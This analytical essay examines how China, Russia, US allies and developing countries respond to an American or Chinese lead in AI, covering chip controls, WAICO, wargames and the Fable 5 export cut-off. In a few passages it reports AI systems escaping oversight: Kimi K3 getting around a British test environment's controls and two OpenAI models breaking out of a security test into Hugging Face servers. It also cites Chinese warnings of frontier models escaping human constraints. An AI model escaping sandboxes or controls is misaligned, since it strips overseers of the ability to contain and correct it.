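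But Beijing does not reject every arrangement that involves the United States. *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reported the Chinese ambassador's account of Xi's September visit, when the two governments held their first AI dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither step limits how fast China can develop AI. If US involvement were the main obstacle, China would probably have avoided these steps too.

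A neutral organisation that imposed the same speed limit would still leave China six months behind. It could instead set a ceiling that both countries could reach, or share its best models with all members, but the United States would then have to give up the lead its leaders say they need to keep.

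## How China, Russia and US allies respond to an American lead

China has a realistic chance of catching up with the United States in AI and Russia has very little, while America's European allies depend on it for chips, cloud services and protection. Their responses to the American lead give some indication of whether other states fear the United States in particular or would resist any leader.

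### Who speaks for China

China's official position is that no single country should dominate AI. Xi Jinping said so in July 2026 at a conference in Shanghai, according to Gulf Times' *China’s Xi says AI should not be dominated by one country* (2026), and PBS reported that he also criticised American curbs on sharing technology. He warned of a "new historical injustice", a phrase that analysts quoted in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) connect with a familiar Chinese account of what countries suffer when they fall behind in a technological revolution.

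China's objection to dominance is older than AI and has not always been about the United States. In the 1970s, Chinese leaders used the word "hegemonism" mainly against the Soviet Union while they were improving relations with Washington.

Chinese diplomats now speak fairly mildly about AI competition. Ambassador Xie Feng said the two countries should be racing to catch up with each other, not wrestling until one loses, according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI*. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, notes that Chen's essay does not mention human extinction. Chen's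 first concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could undermine social stability, and his second was cyber threats. Existing models could do both kinds of harm, so he could worry about them without believing in a decisive strategic advantage.

State media go further in questioning American motives. Xin Qiang, a Fudan University scholar whom Chen interviewed for *Global Times*, said that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages. The newspaper chooses which experts to quote, so such interviews are better evidence of what the party is content to have published than of what Chinese scholars think.

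The most forceful statement came from Victor Gao, a semi-official figure, who told a peace conference in Penang, Malaysia, in September 2026 that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance." ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) presented this as a warning from China and credited the South China Morning Post for Gao's remarks. But Gao is vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, and does not make government policy. The means he mentioned were also less alarming than "never allow" suggests. He expected open-source AI to weaken American dominance and thought China's control of rare earths could limit Washington's ability to turn AI into weapons, but he did not propose sabotage.

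### A contest of adoption

Many Chinese experts expect a long contest over who makes the best use of AI. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, said in the South China Morning Post's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI* (2025) that AI's history so far shows "no giant-step function". He thought other companies would match any one company's breakthrough within months. Meredith Chen and Fan Chen report in *Chinese and US experts agree* that, in Lee's view, Silicon Valley had led Washington to expect one country to squash the others, as companies sometimes do.

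In *China’s AI Strategy*, Di expects the American "AI bubble" to burst and considers China's industry more resilient, though he is gloomier about AI's effect on society. Yang Jianlei's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), published in the party journal *Red Flag Manuscripts*, describes a shift in competition from model size to practical use. Yang thinks this favours China, which has plentiful electricity, a complete industrial base and millions of manufacturers to try out the technology. He also insists that AI is a production tool and not a form of "digital life".

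These beliefs make preventive action less likely. In the earlier illustrative formula, attacking was not worthwhile when a decisive advantage was unlikely. China's restraint may therefore come more from doubts about superintelligence than from any trust in the United States, and it could weaken if those doubts fade.

Some Chinese companies already take faster progress seriously. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a blog post on the Chinese debate, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several AI experts had long insisted that China did not even believe in AGI.

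### The *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion

On 16 November 2026 the Communist Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a much starker view of AI than Yang's. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warned that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that humans do not expect and even threaten human survival, and that no country could manage such risks alone. The journal repeated the warning on its website eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so its editors were evidently comfortable with it.

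Matt Sheehan, an American analyst of Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Other readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The Chinese term, *zhineng baofa*, can also be read more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence.

The fear was not new. According to The Straits Times, China's cyberspace regulator issued a safety framework in 2024 that did not rule out future AI copying itself and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added that AI's intelligence might suddenly leap. Some Chinese scientists had spoken out earlier. Yi Zeng, whose statements appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), signed a 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments.

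Qing's warning about lost control covers frontier models in general, and Chinese models have this problem too. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a British government test environment. But party writers also blame the United States for the risk. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, published on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan (2026) cited the incident as proof that America's market-led approach pays too little attention to safety. A Chinese official who agreed would assign a higher value of m, the chance that the leader loses control of its AI, to an American leader.

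It does not yet appear to drive policy. Qing recommends starting with uncontroversial cooperation on climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because trust between the great powers is too low for more. The article does not call for slower development. A government that expected an American laboratory to set off an uncontrollable explosion soon would probably want more urgent measures. The article also accuses "individual countries" of imposing repeated rounds of export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations.

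### How China is trying to close the gap

China's greatest weakness is computing power. An analysis from King's College London puts AI computing in mid-2025 at 39.7 million petaflops for the United States, half the world's total, and only 400,000 for China, which would be a ratio of about 100 to 1. The Chinese figure is probably much too low, since the same analysis says China has 46% of the world's AI computing clusters, and Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones. But Yang admits that China still depends on foreigners for its best training chips and that its own chip software is incomplete.

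Chinese companies partly make up for this with efficient open-weight models. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, reports that Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, which reduces the computing needed for each answer. He says leading Chinese models cost a fraction as much as comparable closed American ones, in some cases less than a tenth. Giving models away also makes the leader's advantage less valuable, because customers have less reason to pay for a slightly better closed model. Lee regards giving models away as the natural choice for a follower of any nationality.

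Chinese developers have also rented computing power abroad, which lets them use Nvidia chips without importing them. Beijing calls American accusations of large-scale model copying groundless. If the accusations are true, China benefits from the American laboratories' work and so has a reason not to act against them for now.

Beijing has become protective of its own technology too. Marina Zhang (2026) describes how Chinese regulators intervened in a deal involving Manus, a platform for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Officials concluded that its ability to interpret instructions was a "key technology" that needed approval before export. China is sharing some of its AI freely while restricting the export of other parts, much as the United States does.

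### How chip controls affect the threat China sees

The United States imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022. The Commerce Department justified them by saying China could use the chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. A few weeks earlier, national security adviser Jake Sullivan had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

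Washington has a reasonable case for restricting chip exports to China. A chip that trains a chatbot can also train a system that finds targets or writes cyberattacks, and American officials can't easily check what a Chinese company does with it. Controls slow a competitor without violence, and a longer lead could give American laboratories more time to work on safety. The controls also seem to have an effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 is weaker evidence against the controls than it first appeared because, as King's College London notes, the company could use Nvidia chips stockpiled before the ban.

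Chinese analysts see the controls as aimed at much more than weapons. The Biden administration described its policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a few technologies. An analysis from Fudan University argues that the restrictions kept expanding until they covered chip design, manufacturing, software tools, memory and model training, and that by then they targeted China's whole ability to produce frontier AI. It adds that in Trump's second term the aim has shifted again, towards American dominance of the global AI ecosystem.

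The November 2026 rule extended the controls to remote access. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now require a licence if they are in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Washington sees the rule as closing an obvious loophole, since a model trained in Malaysia is as useful to China as one trained in Shanghai. But when Chinese companies rented chips abroad, the United States could still cut off their access in a crisis. Without the option to rent, they have more reason to buy domestic chips, which the United States cannot cut off.

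The timing may have confused Beijing about American intentions. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Trump said they agreed there on joint guardrails for AI.

Export controls can raise two terms in the illustrative formula. They lengthen the American lead, which makes a decisive advantage more likely (a). They may also convince Chinese leaders that Washington would use such an advantage against them (q), since it is already using a smaller advantage to hold China back. Qing's complaint about the controls suggests the second effect is real, though Chinese writers also have a diplomatic interest in stressing it.

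China's AI ambitions predate the broad chip controls, however. In July 2017, five years before those controls, China published a plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In ChinaTechNews' *What the West misses when it judges China’s dogged AI pursuit* (2026), Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, attributes the drive to China's determination not to repeat its failure to industrialise in the nineteenth century, which led to a century of humiliation and unequal treaties. He says the drive is not just about competing with America, but acknowledges that he is guessing at Chinese motives.

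Events in 2025 support his view. Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market, but Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. The regulators called in Nvidia to explain whether the chip had hidden access points, which suggests distrust of an American supplier. They may also have been protecting sales for Chinese chipmakers. Either way, easier access to American chips did not end the search for alternatives. Yang even welcomes outside pressure because he thinks it encourages innovation. The controls have probably made China's counter-racing more urgent and focused more of it on chips, but some form of it would have happened anyway.

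### Russia's smaller set of options

Russia objects to an American lead in similar terms but can do much less to close it. Vladimir Putin told students in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world and that nobody should have a monopoly. In November 2023 he called Western dominance of AI unacceptable and dangerous, and complained that Western models ignored Russian culture. By then, sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine had cut Russia off from the best chips, and many of its programmers had left. At the end of 2024 Putin ordered his government and Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops AI models, to work with China on AI.

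Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project. This is more worrying because Russia has capable hackers. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a group linked to Russian foreign intelligence had read the emails of some of its senior executives. That was espionage, but this kind of access can also help a saboteur.

Russia's response to American missile defence may be the best guide to how it would react to another threatening American technology. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty that limited such defences, and Russian leaders feared that interceptors would eventually make their nuclear weapons useless. In 2012 the head of Russia's general staff, Nikolai Makarov, threatened a pre-emptive strike on planned American missile defence sites in eastern Europe. The United States built the sites in Romania and Poland, and Russia did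 not attack them. Instead, it developed new weapons to evade the defences, including a nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile that Putin presented in 2018 as an answer to American interceptors.

If Russia treated American AI as it treated American missile defence, it would threaten an attack, seek Chinese help and spend heavily on keeping its nuclear forces able to retaliate. That precedent would be less reassuring if American AI improved within months, because Russia had sixteen years between the end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Putin's announcement of new nuclear weapons in 2018.

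### Allies want alternatives

US allies mostly accept the American lead, and some have joined arrangements that support it. Japan, Britain and Australia have signed Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, according to Fortune (2026). India has signed too, although it refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty would have required India to give up nuclear weapons, whereas Pax Silica gives members a place in the US supply chain.

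European governments accept American protection but want to depend less on American technology. According to Zhou, the European Union has set aside €20 billion for "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI, and backs a mix of suppliers that includes Chinese open-weight models. Zhou, as a Chinese writer, has some interest in emphasising European doubts about the United States, but also describes how limited Europe's independence is. Europe gets 60% of its AI chips from Nvidia and relies heavily on American capital, so building more computing centres in Europe could mean buying more from Nvidia.

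Even a friendly leading state can make decisions that leave its allies exposed. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have given ten EU members unrestricted access to American AI chips and limited how many the other seventeen could buy. Poland and Portugal were among the seventeen, and learned that NATO membership did not guarantee them equal treatment. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. Decisions by American companies can also leave allies exposed. OpenAI suspended a large computing project in north-east England in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation. Industrial electricity costs about four times as much in Britain as in America, according to Zhou, and a grid connection can take three to eight years.

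European concern also has political causes. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland, a Danish territory. That June, Denmark's digital ministry said it would start replacing Microsoft's office software. The Associated Press reported the same year that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to a Microsoft email account after American sanctions, although Microsoft said it had not cut off services to the court. Neither dispute was about AI, but both showed Europeans that an ally's software could be used to pressure them.

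European governments would gain little from sabotaging American AI. They don't expect the United States to destroy their states or remove them from power, so they fear a much smaller loss than Chinese leaders might. Sabotage would also damage systems that their own companies use and risk the alliance that protects them from Russia.

### Which responses depend on an American leader

Only the United States has led in AI, so nobody can observe how the same governments would treat another leader. The timing and targets of their responses to the American lead still provide some clues.

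Counter-racing seems to be the response that depends least on who leads. China set its AI targets before the US imposed chip controls, and its companies would have much the same commercial reasons to release open-weight models if the leader were Japanese or European. Russia would presumably protect its nuclear deterrent against anyone who could threaten it. Even allies that trust the leader want some suppliers of their own. These governments are guarding against dependence on any leader that can withdraw its technology.

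The leader's American identity has more effect on how suspicious these states are and how far they might go in response. China's security minister singled out American cyber models, Chinese regulators questioned an American chip, and Danish officials began to reconsider Microsoft after an American president had threatened their territory. The contrast between Europe and China also supports this. Both are behind and want independence, but European governments, unlike China's, do not treat the American lead as a possible threat to their survival. That difference comes partly from China's greater power, since Washington has little reason to contain Europe, which is not competing with it for dominance.

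China's complaint about chip controls is harder to classify. The United States imposed the controls because it regards China as a rival, so they are evidence about this particular leader. But any other leader that withheld chips would leave China with the same shortage and the same reason to make its own. Neutrality would therefore make little difference to counter-racing unless the leader also supplied the technology or allowed China to obtain it.

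## How the United States and others would respond to a Chinese lead

Chinese leaders promise to share AI more widely than the United States does, so some states might accept a Chinese lead more readily than an American one. Nobody can observe this directly because China has never led in AI. The available evidence comes from simulations, advice to the US government, American statements about falling behind, and the choices other countries already make between Chinese and American technology.

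### A simulated Chinese crash programme

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, an exercise that RAND ran six times. Players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. First they learned from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked the government for help.

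The exercise belongs to a series whose players include policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. According to Rich Girven of RAND, the series had included 52 two-hour runs and more than 1,400 player-hours by the time the first report appeared. At that average of about 13 players per run, Two Moonshots probably involved around 80 people.

Players often wanted to speed up American work by investing more and relaxing energy regulations. They also discussed giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Some recommended countering China's progress, while those most worried about safety would have given up part of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

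The players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, quick enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. This fits the earlier illustrative formula, in which the case for attacking depends heavily on the chance of a decisive advantage (a).

But in the scenario an American company claims to have reached AGI and China never takes the lead, so the exercise shows how Americans might react to the fear of a Chinese lead rather than to an actual one. China was also the challenger in all six runs, so the results don't show how much of that fear is specific to China. RAND could test this by running the same scenario with Japan as the challenger.

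### What a country that is behind might do

Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, considers a Chinese lead more directly in an August 2026 CNAS study. He divides the contest into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. He doubts that reaching AGI first would automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence at a reasonable cost. This could give the other country some time to respond.

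The country that is behind, which Stokes calls the "laggard state", could sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, according to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). The United States could also bomb Chinese data centres, possibly before China had finished building AGI. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama* quotes Stokes's warning that this would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, called the idea of striking data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness".

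Stokes thinks theft is easier to justify because, he says, China has a history of stealing American technology. But he notes that American intelligence agencies have not for decades been organised to steal technological secrets.

These are one analyst's proposals, not American policy, but they show that an experienced American can see a Chinese lead as grounds for considering preventive action, much as Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to see an American one. A Chinese official who read the study might also conclude that Washington would be just as ruthless if it stayed ahead.

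### How strongly Washington wants to stay ahead

If China took the lead, the United States would almost certainly race to catch up. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. It wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they needed. The commission made these recommendations while the United States was ahead, and would presumably have asked for at least as much if the country had been behind.

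The commission's advice did not bind Congress, and critics said the commission had offered little evidence that China was running a similar programme. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared in his order to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Its purpose was to use AI and government data to speed up scientific research, not to build AGI.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas became popular among American policymakers after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever reached it first would dominate for good. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the third idea, arguing that AI has no clear finish line and that competitors will copy any advance. It points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. If this argument is right,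 a Chinese lead would probably be temporary too, and the United States would have little reason for desperate measures against it.

American companies also encourage the government to aim for a larger lead. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping China from evading export controls and copying American models. That would be well above the 2026 lead of four to nine months. The company may fear a Chinese lead, but it would also gain commercially if its Chinese competitors fell further behind.

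Governments can make statements like these without acting on them, so the American response to Sputnik is better evidence. Within a year of the Soviet Union launching the first satellite in October 1957, the United States set up a new military research agency and NASA, and passed a law to fund science education. It also built missiles to close a "missile gap" that turned out to favour the United States. It did not attack Soviet launch sites. This precedent suggests that the United States would probably race to catch up with China, but it is weaker evidence about sabotage, because the Soviet Union led only in rocketry and the United States had far more nuclear weapons.

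### What China offers other countries

China's open-weight models address a common fear about depending on a leader, which is losing access. A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it even after a quarrel with Beijing. It can also run the model on its own computers, so its data need not go to China. But it has no guarantee of getting the next version.

China has released these models while trying to catch up, and it might not continue if it took the lead. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, already expects that China's most powerful models will no longer be freely downloadable. If China had the world's best AI, its government would have more to lose by giving it away, and the government's intervention in the Manus deal shows that it will restrict exports of technology it considers important.

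China also offers training. In July 2026 Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If divided evenly, that is seven or eight places a year for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. This may win goodwill but would do little to reduce their dependence on a leader.

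China's most ambitious offer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Li told an audience with many delegates from developing countries that AI could become a monopoly (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*).

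Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August there were 38 signatories, about a fifth of United Nations members.

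WAICO is based in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but gives no voting rules. Those rules will matter a great deal if China leads in AI, because WAICO would restrain China far more if the other members could outvote it than if it had a veto. WAICO is outside the UN system, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He said the next day that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

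Joining WAICO is only weak evidence that a country would accept a Chinese lead. Members can keep using American AI, and may have joined only to get Chinese technology or a say in the rules. Vietnam joined even though it fought a border war with China in 1979 and still disputes parts of the South China Sea with it.

### Washington tells countries to choose

In August 2026 the US government was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese camps, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). China had just published a paper at the United Nations saying every country had the right to choose its own path in digital technology. Washington's letter could make that message more attractive. Later that month, Stokes advised the United States to offer democratic alternatives to Chinese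 AI while avoiding unnecessary limits on other countries' choices.

China is only one reason the United States opposes WAICO. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Washington might therefore have stayed out of a similar organisation based in Geneva.

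### How other governments choose

JPMorganChase describes the United States as concentrating on the most capable models and hardware, and China as spreading cheaper, "good enough" models and exporting the technology to run them. Developing countries may find China's offer more useful even if they trust neither country.

African governments have already made this choice with telephone networks. By common estimates, the Chinese company Huawei built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had paid for and built, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it, and the African Union kept working with Huawei. Low prices and Chinese loans seem to have mattered more than the suspicion of spying.

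Brazil has reasons to be wary of both countries. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the United States had spied on Brazil's president, and in 2025 Trump imposed a 50% tariff partly because Brazil was prosecuting former president Jair Bolsonaro. Brazil let Huawei supply its commercial 5G networks but planned a separate, more secure network for the government. It is also a founding member of WAICO.

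Asian governments differ widely in how they treat Chinese AI. Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, banned its government agencies from using DeepSeek in early 2025. At about the same time, India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid both DeepSeek and ChatGPT for official work. Singapore cooperates closely with the American military, but its national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen over Meta's Llama as the basis for a model of South-East Asian languages. A Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system using Huawei chips in May 2025 and withdrew the statement a day later.

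European governments have been more cautious about China. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app on privacy grounds in January 2025, and no EU country was among WAICO's founders. Britain agreed in January 2020 to give Huawei a limited part in its 5G network, then reversed the decision that July after American sanctions threatened Huawei's chip supply. A country's choice can therefore reflect American pressure as well as its own view of China.

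Public trust also favours the United States over China, though not by much. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 37% of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27% for China and 53% for the European Union.

These are choices about ordinary products, and a government can usually reverse them. Buying a cheap Chinese chatbot does not mean a country would let China gain a decisive strategic advantage.

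### Whether the fears are symmetrical

Americans and Chinese often view each other's promises with the same suspicion. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats Xi's July 2026 speech against an AI monopoly as a declaration that China intended to dominate the United States in AI. Two months later, Chinese experts dismissed American proposals for a joint slowdown as an attempt to contain China. Neither reading is absurd, since a government that wants to lead has good reason to sound cooperative.

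The two sides fear different losses. Chinese leaders fear that the United States might use a decisive advantage to end Communist Party rule. American leaders have less reason to expect China to replace their system of government, and are more likely to fear losing Taiwan, their Asian alliances and their position as the strongest power. A modest American lead may therefore frighten Beijing more than a modest Chinese lead would frighten Washington. But if either side's lead were overwhelming, the other would depend on its goodwill.

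Other countries' views differ even more. The table gives rough guesses based on their alliances and past dealings with each leader.

| Outsider | Likely response to an American lead | Likely response to a Chinese lead | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Acceptance | Resistance | Alliance with the United States and a territorial dispute with China |
| European Union | Acceptance, while seeking alternatives | Stronger resistance | American protection and China's ties with Russia |
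| India | Cautious acceptance | Resistance | Deadly border clashes with China, most recently in 2020 |
| Brazil | Caution | Caution | Little difference, since it has quarrelled with Washington but has no military dispute with Beijing |
| Russia | Resistance | Uneasy acceptance | Hostility to the United States and dependence on China |

The form of government explains these differences less well. Brazil and Indonesia are democracies, yet both helped to found WAICO. Vietnam is a one-party communist state like China but has long tried to avoid depending on it. All else equal, a democracy may still be more comfortable with an American lead, but shared enemies, old wars and access to technology often matter more.

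Friendship with China might not survive a very large Chinese lead either. Russia now relies on Chinese technology and helped to found WAICO, but it fought China on their border in 1969. A Russian government that would accept a six-month Chinese lead might object if Chinese AI became able to find Russian submarines.

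## How states see a company in the lead

A foreign government might see Anthropic or OpenAI as a business with its own interests and customers all over the world, or as a privately owned part of American power. The difference matters because a company has no army of its own, so its lead may seem less threatening to a government that sees it as separate from the American state.

### AlphaGo and the Chinese military

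In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Xiao, in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025), used more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to study how the People's Liberation Army reacted. To estimate how much the army would have published on AI without AlphaGo, Xiao used the synthetic control method. This method combines comparison cases into a blend that followed the same path as the case being studied before an event, and treats any later gap between the two as the event's effect.

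Military publications on AI increased significantly after AlphaGo's release, which Xiao calls a "Sputnik moment" for China. The texts suggest this was because Chinese military researchers took DeepMind's capabilities as a signal of American AI power, even though DeepMind was based in London. They evidently cared more about its American owner than its location, so an American AI company might gain little by moving to a neutral country.

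Xiao's findings show that Chinese researchers counted DeepMind towards American power, but not that they thought the US government controlled it. Foreigners can similarly treat Toyota's success as a sign of Japanese industrial strength without thinking that the Japanese government runs the company. Military researchers also had a reason to emphasize American progress, since it helped them argue for more funding.

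The US government makes a similar assumption about Chinese companies. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, partly because Chinese law obliges companies to help the state's intelligence services. Each government therefore has reason to expect the other not to treat its companies as independent.

### How a government can direct a company

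The simplest channel is procurement. Patell and Guest cite the Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. These sums are small for such companies, so the contracts alone give the government little control over them. But the contracts do give the military access to the companies' models, and rivals worry about that most.

The president also has emergency powers, and the government can exert some control over a company without owning it. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, it can make a company accept its orders and fill them before anyone else's. It can also limit foreign stakes in sensitive companies, and it already decides which employees of arms manufacturers may see classified work.

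Security cooperation is a less forceful channel. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give American officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to share its threat intelligence reports before publication, and to set aside computing power for government testing and research. The stated purpose is to make models safer, but a Chinese official could still reasonably conclude that the US government will have each new system before any foreign government does.

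Export licensing gives the US government its most direct control over foreigners' access, and in June 2026 it used this power against allies as well as rivals.

### The Fable 5 cut-off

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

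The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. If that is right, the order denied America's allies a capability that a Chinese model already had, though Anthropic had a commercial interest in reporting this result.

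After the Fable 5 ban, foreign governments that had dealt with Anthropic as a supplier took their complaints to Washington and treated the US government as the party in charge. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), the European Union opened talks with the White House. Days earlier, Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos for the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Next Web also reported that the British prime minister's office asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

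On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

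The order strengthened Europe's existing wish for its own suppliers. The European Commission's spokesperson for technological sovereignty said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. French politicians urged more support for Mistral, the French AI company.

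The cut-off lasted 18 days, and the government's stated concern was a security flaw, so it provides little evidence about whether Washington would use a decisive strategic advantage to dominate others. It is much better evidence about who controls an American model when the company and the government disagree.

Another part of Xiao's dissertation suggests that European independence could provoke a further cut-off. Xiao argues that states often impose economic sanctions when their leverage is about to disappear, not when it is strongest. The United States restricted chip exports as China approached technological independence, and Russia used its energy exports as a weapon while Europe was finding other suppliers. By the same logic, Washington might be most tempted to withhold AI from a country that would soon be able to manage without American systems.

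### Where companies and governments disagree

A company with customers abroad has a financial reason to resist its government. Anthropic complied with the June order but objected publicly that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. A government department would be unlikely to criticise its own government so openly.

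The sharpest disagreement so far was over military use. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, then labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain. *Anthropic's Mythos, Fable blocked after US bans foreign use* (Howard, 2026) described the June ban as the company's second clash with the government over the use of its technology.

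The February dispute is good evidence that Anthropic has its own preferences, because it lost government business by holding to them. But Anthropic's limits offer a rival state little protection. The first covers surveillance of Americans, not of Chinese or Russians. The second concerns autonomous weapons, and Anthropic's main objection was that current models are too unreliable to control them, which better models could change. A government can also often find another supplier when several companies have comparable models. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days, though it said its contract contained similar limits.

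A public refusal can even make the host government look worse, because it reveals to other countries what the government asked for. A Chinese analyst following the dispute might lower q (the chance of hostile use in the earlier formula) for Anthropic but raise it for Washington.

China benefits little from the companies' interest in foreign customers. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in 2024, and Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies in 2025. These companies have more commercial reason to defend access for Germany or Japan than for China. A company could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its models' rules, but a rival state would still have to consider who could change those rules.

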